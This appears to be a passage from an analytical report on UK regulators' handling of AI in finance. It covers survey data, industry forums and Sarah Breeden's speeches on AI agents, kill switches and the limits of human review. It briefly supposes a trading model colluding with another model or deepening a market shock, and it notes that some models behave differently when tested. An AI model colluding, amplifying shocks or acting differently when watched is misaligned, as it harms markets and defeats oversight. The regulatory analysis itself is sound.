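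They were less confident about keeping a human in the loop. In February they warned that this would become harder as agents moved from back offices into markets, and in June they noted that it may not be practical everywhere. One difficulty is the number of actions to check. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day and a person spends a minute checking each one, the firm needs more than ten reviewers working eight-hour days. At five seconds each, one reviewer could check all 5,000 in about seven hours, but would probably miss any error that wasn't obvious.

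As an alternative, members suggested more testing, including simulated crises and unexpected inputs. Testing can reveal weaknesses before a system goes live. It cannot cover every situation, so it does not fully replace a person who can stop a particular payment, and a firm could use both for high-stakes actions.

### The roundtables of late 2025

The Bank held its three roundtables on AI adoption separately, one each for global systemically important banks, other UK banks and insurers. The Bank reported that most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance. Most also saw no case for a Bank or PRA sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out AI, because the FCA already offered suitable testing schemes. They complained more about differences between countries' rules, data protection requirements and slow contract negotiations with AI suppliers. Several wanted the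 Bank to bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for suppliers.

In the same discussions, several participants thought their traditional way of validating models, which emphasises understanding how inputs lead to outputs, would have to change as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more testing and monitoring of whole systems, within the existing principles. Firms may therefore support the rules without yet knowing how to comply with them when they use the newest systems.

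Supervisors had also found shortcomings. The PRA spoke to 21 firms at its October 2025 meetings with chief risk officers, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence and machine* (2025). In its slides for those meetings, the PRA concluded that firms did not monitor AI models often enough. For example, a check every six months may be too infrequent for a model that keeps recalibrating itself. Firms' policies also generally lacked numerical limits for judging when performance had become unacceptable.

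The Bank and the PRA later used the roundtables to defend their approach. In what appears to be their April 2026 letter to ministers, which regalert.today reposted, they cite the firms' support for the PRA's framework. They also accept that risk management must evolve as firms adopt more complex AI, and promise to repeat the roundtables in 2026.

### How much weight to give the advice

Discussion can bring up problems that a survey of which models banks use could easily miss. AIPPF members explained that banks rarely learn which of their reports of suspicious activity turned out to be genuine, so their models for detecting money laundering lack reliable examples to learn from. They also pointed out that some banks had adopted AI for lending decisions but not for calculating capital, which could conflict with a requirement to use the same models for both. But the Consortium's minutes often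 attribute a point to "a member" or "some members", so they are a poor guide to how common a problem is.

Firms cannot safely discuss some information in these forums. The AIPPF's terms warned that revealing prices or company strategy to competitors could break competition law, and that even firms that stayed silent might face prosecution. Consortium members must follow competition law too. But to find out whether many firms' trading models would sell the same assets in a crisis, regulators would need details of those firms' strategies, which they would have to get from each firm privately.

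Meetings take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what someone said but not reveal who said it. Readers of the minutes can't tell whether a remark came from a bank, a supplier or an academic. But the regulators in the room know who said what, so the rule offers little protection to someone whose employer has failed to comply with regulations.

Many members, like many who replied to DP5/22, work for firms that would bear the cost of stricter regulation. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Bloomberg each have an employee on the Consortium. All three companies are now critical third parties, so they have a direct interest in how regulators treat concentration. The government's two AI champions for financial services are Harriet Rees of Starling, a member of both forums, and Rohit Dhawan, an original Consortium member. Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services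 AI initiative* (2026) reports that the government reappointed both in November to a programme meant to speed up AI adoption.

These interests matter less when members describe how systems fail, because members have practical experience and little reason to exaggerate their own difficulties. Their support for standardised incident reporting is also fairly credible, since their employers would have to do the reporting. Their advice to leave the rules alone or relax risk ratings deserves less weight unless supervisors' findings support it.

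Outsiders could better judge the advice if they could read the workshops' full analysis. The AIPPF had to publish a final document, but the regulators did not originally expect to publish the Consortium's workshop outputs. In June 2026 the co-chairs promised to combine the outputs in a final publication later in the year, and said members' feedback would inform a second phase. By early December there was no public sign of the publication or the second phase. Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, has run a comparable forum more openly. Its *FIFAI II* is part of a series of reports on individual workshops, including one on risks to consumers.

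## How has Breeden used the findings in public?

In October 2024 Breeden relied heavily on the third survey to argue that AI in finance needed close attention but no new rules yet. By June 2026 she doubted that people could keep checking everything AI agents do, but she cited no survey results to support that view. Some figures in her 2024 speech differ from those the regulators published three weeks later, and one difference weakens what she said about accountability.

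### The Hong Kong speech

Breeden previewed the survey on 31 October 2024 at a conference in Hong Kong. She reported that 75% of responding firms used AI, and that some of the most common uses posed little risk to financial stability. For example, 41% of firms used it to improve internal processes and 26% to support customers. Firms also used it to combat cyber attacks (37%), fraud (33%) and money laundering (20%).

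She thought the uses that were just emerging could matter more:

| Use | Firms using AI for it | Further firms planning to within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk assessment | 16% | 19% |
| Algorithmic trading | 11% | 9% |
| Capital management | 4% | 10% |

If every firm carried out its plans, the share using AI would more than double in credit risk assessment and more than triple in capital management. But these are shares of firms, not of lending or trading. The 11% in algorithmic trading is about 13 firms, which could be small brokers or the largest dealers.

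Breeden then described five features that set AI apart from earlier models. It can change as it learns, its results can be hard to explain, it trains on very broad data, its users tend to rely on the same few suppliers, and it can act without a person. She used survey figures only for the last two. She noted that the top three model providers' share had risen from 18% in 2022 to 44%, and warned that a fault in one widely used foundation model could affect the whole system. She also said that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. She conceded that people's reasoning can be opaque too, but said that regulators can hold a person to account.

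For the other three features, she relied on reasoning and hypothetical cases. For example, she said a trading model built to make money might learn that it earns more by making a market shock worse or by colluding with another model.

Breeden called it "striking" that only a third of firms said they completely understood their AI. She did not expect the figure to be 100% for a technology that changes so fast, but she wanted managers and boards to oversee AI more rigorously as it moved into lending, capital and trading.

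Even so, Breeden concluded that the Bank did not yet need to change its technology-agnostic approach or introduce macroprudential measures. She said the approach seemed to have worked well and firms had been cautious. But that caution makes the approach's apparent success less reassuring, because if firms had mostly kept AI away from risky decisions, the rules had not yet been tested hard.

She also said she might change her mind if firms began to make material use of AI for trading or core risk assessment. Regulators might then have to reconsider which companies they regulate, and perhaps set requirements for the developers of models that firms cannot inspect themselves. She asked whether the existing rules could ensure that firms understand models that keep changing after they go into use, and constrain them where necessary.

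Breeden gave no figure for "material" use, and the survey could not have supplied one because it counted firms and use cases, not the money at stake. She acknowledged that waiting for such use has a drawback, because risks are hard to address once a technology has spread through a system, and she cited a newspaper report on Londoners' opposition to a ban on Uber. By the time AI is plainly material to trading, many firms may depend on it and resist restrictions. Her answer was to prepare early, through the AI Consortium and an assessment by the FPC.

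### How the speech differs from the survey report

The regulators published the full results on 21 November 2024. Four of the figures do not match the speech, at least as the Bank for International Settlements reproduces it:

| Subject | Breeden's speech | Survey report |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in 2022 | 53% | 58% |
| Automated decisions | 55% of use cases, split about evenly between semi-autonomous and completely automatic | 55% of use cases, with 2% of all use cases fully autonomous |
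| Top three model providers | 44% of the third-party models that firms used | 44% of the model providers that firms named |
| Complete understanding | A third of respondents | 34% of firms using AI or planning to |

The 53% figure for 2022 is probably a mistake. The survey had 71 respondents, and no whole number of them rounds to 53%, because 37 is 52% and 38 is 54%. The Bank of England's later figure of 58% matches 41 respondents, and it makes the rise between the two surveys 17 points rather than 22. That is still fast growth for two years, so the correction only slightly weakens Breeden's claim that the use of AI was growing fast.

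The difference over automated decisions is much larger. An even split of the 55% would make about 27% of all use cases completely automatic, more than ten times the 2% that the regulators reported as fully autonomous. But "automatic" and "autonomous" may not mean the same thing. A program that blocks every card payment above a certain fraud score is automatic because it acts without a person, but a firm might not call it autonomous, because it follows a fixed cut-off and has only two options.

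The published figures are consistent with a large group of such systems. The regulators put semi-autonomous systems at 24%, apparently of the automated use cases. If the figure was really 24% of all use cases, adding the 2% that were fully autonomous and another 2% that the regulators labelled "automation with dynamic models" would give 28%. That would leave 27% of all use cases with some other kind of automation, roughly the same share as the semi-autonomous systems. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the numbers well.

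On either explanation, Breeden's point about accountability was weaker than it sounded. She had warned that models could make decisions without a senior manager who understood the reasons and took responsibility. That problem would already have been widespread if more than a quarter of use cases worked that way, but at 2% it was mostly a future risk, though a few autonomous systems could still do serious harm if they handled important decisions. A fixed cut-off is less worrying, because a manager can approve it in advance and take responsibility for it.

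Her description of the 44% overstated what the survey measured, because firms listed their main suppliers but did not report how much they used each one. The rise from 18% still supports her view that firms were converging on the same suppliers.

The finding on understanding is the most robust. The 34% who claimed complete understanding are a share of a group that includes firms only planning to use AI. Even if none of those firms claimed complete understanding, the share among existing users would be at most about 39%.

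The first three differences made AI's growth look faster, its decisions more autonomous and its supply more concentrated than the survey had shown. The published figures were therefore at least as consistent as Breeden's own with her conclusion that new rules could wait.

### The FPC's monitoring plan

The FPC published its promised assessment on 9 April 2025. The Bank of England, writing on the committee's behalf, named four areas to watch: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber threats. The survey was to provide evidence on the first three, for example through questions to firms about underwriting, trading decisions and third-party implementations. For cyber threats, the FPC listed other sources, including supervisors and an industry taskforce. When it discussed autonomy, it cited the 2% figure but not the even split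 from Hong Kong.

The AI Consortium first met the following month. The FPC expected it to help the Bank understand how firms' use of AI was changing and to identify good practice. The Bank also intended to ask the consortium's members about the monitoring plan.

Conversations had already given the FPC information about trading that the survey could not. Trading firms and hedge funds were experimenting with neural networks that could trade with very little human involvement, but those in actual use mostly worked within fixed rules and with a human in the loop. Good data was scarce in many markets, and a network could behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those it had trained on. A survey result such as "11% use AI for algorithmic trading" does not distinguish an experiment with such a network from a decision tree that a firm has used for years.

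The FPC also wanted more replies from under-represented sectors in the next survey. The 2026 survey drew 196 replies, up from 118, but the mix of respondents also changed, which makes comparison with earlier years harder. The FPC was considering later use of AI-related incident reports and exercises that test the whole system, which would depend less on who chooses to answer a questionnaire.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

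In a January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. Replying for the Bank on 1 April, Breeden cited the surveys and the Consortium as evidence that the Bank was paying attention, but quoted no survey results, the latest of which dated from 2024. She judged that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in ways that threatened the financial system, but that the risk could rise quickly because they intended to use more of both. The FPC had asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

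When the Committee published the letter on 16 April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) led with the Bank's use of scenario analysis and simulations. The Committee had asked for something slightly different, stress tests that would prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. The Bank uses scenario analysis to explore how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, and simulations to study whether AI agents would trade alike. Both could improve later tests, and Breeden said the scenarios would inform the Bank's wider stress testing, but neither tests whether a particular bank could withstand a market shock driven by AI. The Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, which come closer to testing firms' readiness, though for a different kind of shock.

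The Committee had also urged the FPC to use its power to make recommendations if the Treasury was slow to designate critical third parties. Breeden promised only that the FPC would monitor the regime. The Treasury made its first designations three months later.

The "wait and see" charge fits the Bank's rule-making better than its research. Besides the surveys, forums and simulations, Breeden could point to an industry group, co-chaired by the Bank, that had produced guidance on AI risks and a model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and financial firms. But the Bank was waiting for stronger evidence before it changed the rules, and Breeden promised to act "when justified" without saying what would justify it. A regulator can reasonably wait if early rules might be badly aimed, but her own warning in Hong Kong about acting too late supports the Committee's side of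 the argument.

On the day Breeden replied to the Committee, she and Sam Woods, who then ran the PRA, also sent three ministers the plan for safe AI innovation that the government had requested in January, according to TLT's *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI innovation*.

### The Sintra speech

Breeden spoke more urgently at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, at the end of June 2026. The Bank for International Settlements dates her speech to 29 June, while Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks* reports that she spoke on a panel there on 30 June.

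Breeden began with the speed of AI progress. In 2019 the length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months, and by 2024 about every four. Advances in cyber capabilities that spring suggested the pace might have increased again. This is a problem for a survey that takes place every two years, because in that time the length of task grows about 11-fold at the 2019 rate and 64-fold at the 2024 rate. Firms' use of AI changes much less, because they adopt it more slowly than developers improve it, but a survey may still miss a whole generation of systems.

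This may be one reason Breeden used no survey findings at Sintra. She drew instead on measurements of AI capabilities, including work by the government's AI Security Institute. She relied on a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, for her statement that trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

Breeden's most immediate concern was cyber attacks. AI was uncovering many software flaws, and attackers could study a published fix to find the flaw it repaired, then attack firms that had not installed the fix. She therefore wanted firms to recover quickly as well as defend themselves. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during an attack, as under a Ukrainian scheme launched in 2022, and whether key firms should be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch.

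Breeden worried that AI trading agents might respond to the same events in the same way and so make a crisis worse. In Hong Kong she had suggested stress tests to study how trading models interact. By the time of the Sintra speech, the Bank was running experiments with the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

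Consumers mostly let AI agents recommend purchases but made the payments themselves, though companies were working to automate payment too. Breeden wanted regulation and industry standards to settle how a customer authorises an agent, especially for a series of payments, and who is liable for fraud and errors, such as when an agent told to "refill my fridge" orders the wrong things.

She then concluded that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic, so finance might need "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks". This was the real change from 2024, when she had asked where a human should be in the loop. Her better-known remark, that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents, repeated a point she had made in Hong Kong, where she said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous, evolving models". Reuters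 nevertheless treated the remark as a possible shift in the Bank's position.

Members of the AI Consortium had made several similar points, some at the 3 June meeting that Breeden co-chaired. They thought human review might not be practical everywhere, and some believed AI was advancing much faster than before. Participants in an earlier Consortium workshop had wanted supervisors to ask whether the financial system as a whole could observe, test and contain AI. At Sintra, Breeden asked much the same about trading agents. According to a footnote to her remarks on governance, the Bank is exploring these issues in the Consortium.

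The similarity does not show that the members influenced her. She helped run the meeting, so she may have brought some of these ideas to it, and everyone there had seen the same advances in AI that spring.

Breeden's emphasis on kill switches differed from that of some members, who had warned in February that an emergency shutdown could block payments across the financial system. She was discussing a halt to trading, which markets already use through circuit breakers. A short pause in trading can give people time to find out what has gone wrong, but a pause in payments can leave businesses unable to pay wages or suppliers. The members' objection therefore doesn't apply to her suggestion, but it would still apply to a switch that stopped agents of every kind.

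Consortium members had proposed more testing where human review is impractical. Breeden pointed out that testing has a weakness too, because some models behave differently in tests than in real use. This strengthens the case for fixed limits on an agent's actions, which members had also discussed.

### Later statements

The Treasury Committee wrote to the Bank again on 25 June, this time about frontier AI and cyber security. The Governor, Bailey (2026), replied himself on 9 July. Breeden spoke about AI again in September, in an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* (2026) about how regulators can promote innovation and protect stability as AI becomes more autonomous.

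The fourth survey came out on 26 October. A month later, Breeden presented the FPC's latest *Financial Stability Report* in a video. In it, the Bank of England warned that AI agents had become more sophisticated, and that recent incidents had shown how hard they are to control, both individually and when they interact. It judged that these developments were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. This is the view of the whole committee, and Breeden does not appear to have given her own reading of the survey by early December.

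The new figures are relevant to the conditions she set in Hong Kong. She had said firms might struggle to meet the Bank's standards if they used complex models from outside suppliers for important work. In 2026, third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, and only 24% of firms said they deeply understood their third-party AI. Not all of those systems are foundation models, but the situation she described has become more common. The evidence on trading is less clear. Few firms let agents execute trades, but her condition covered any material use of AI in trading, including models that only advise a human trader.
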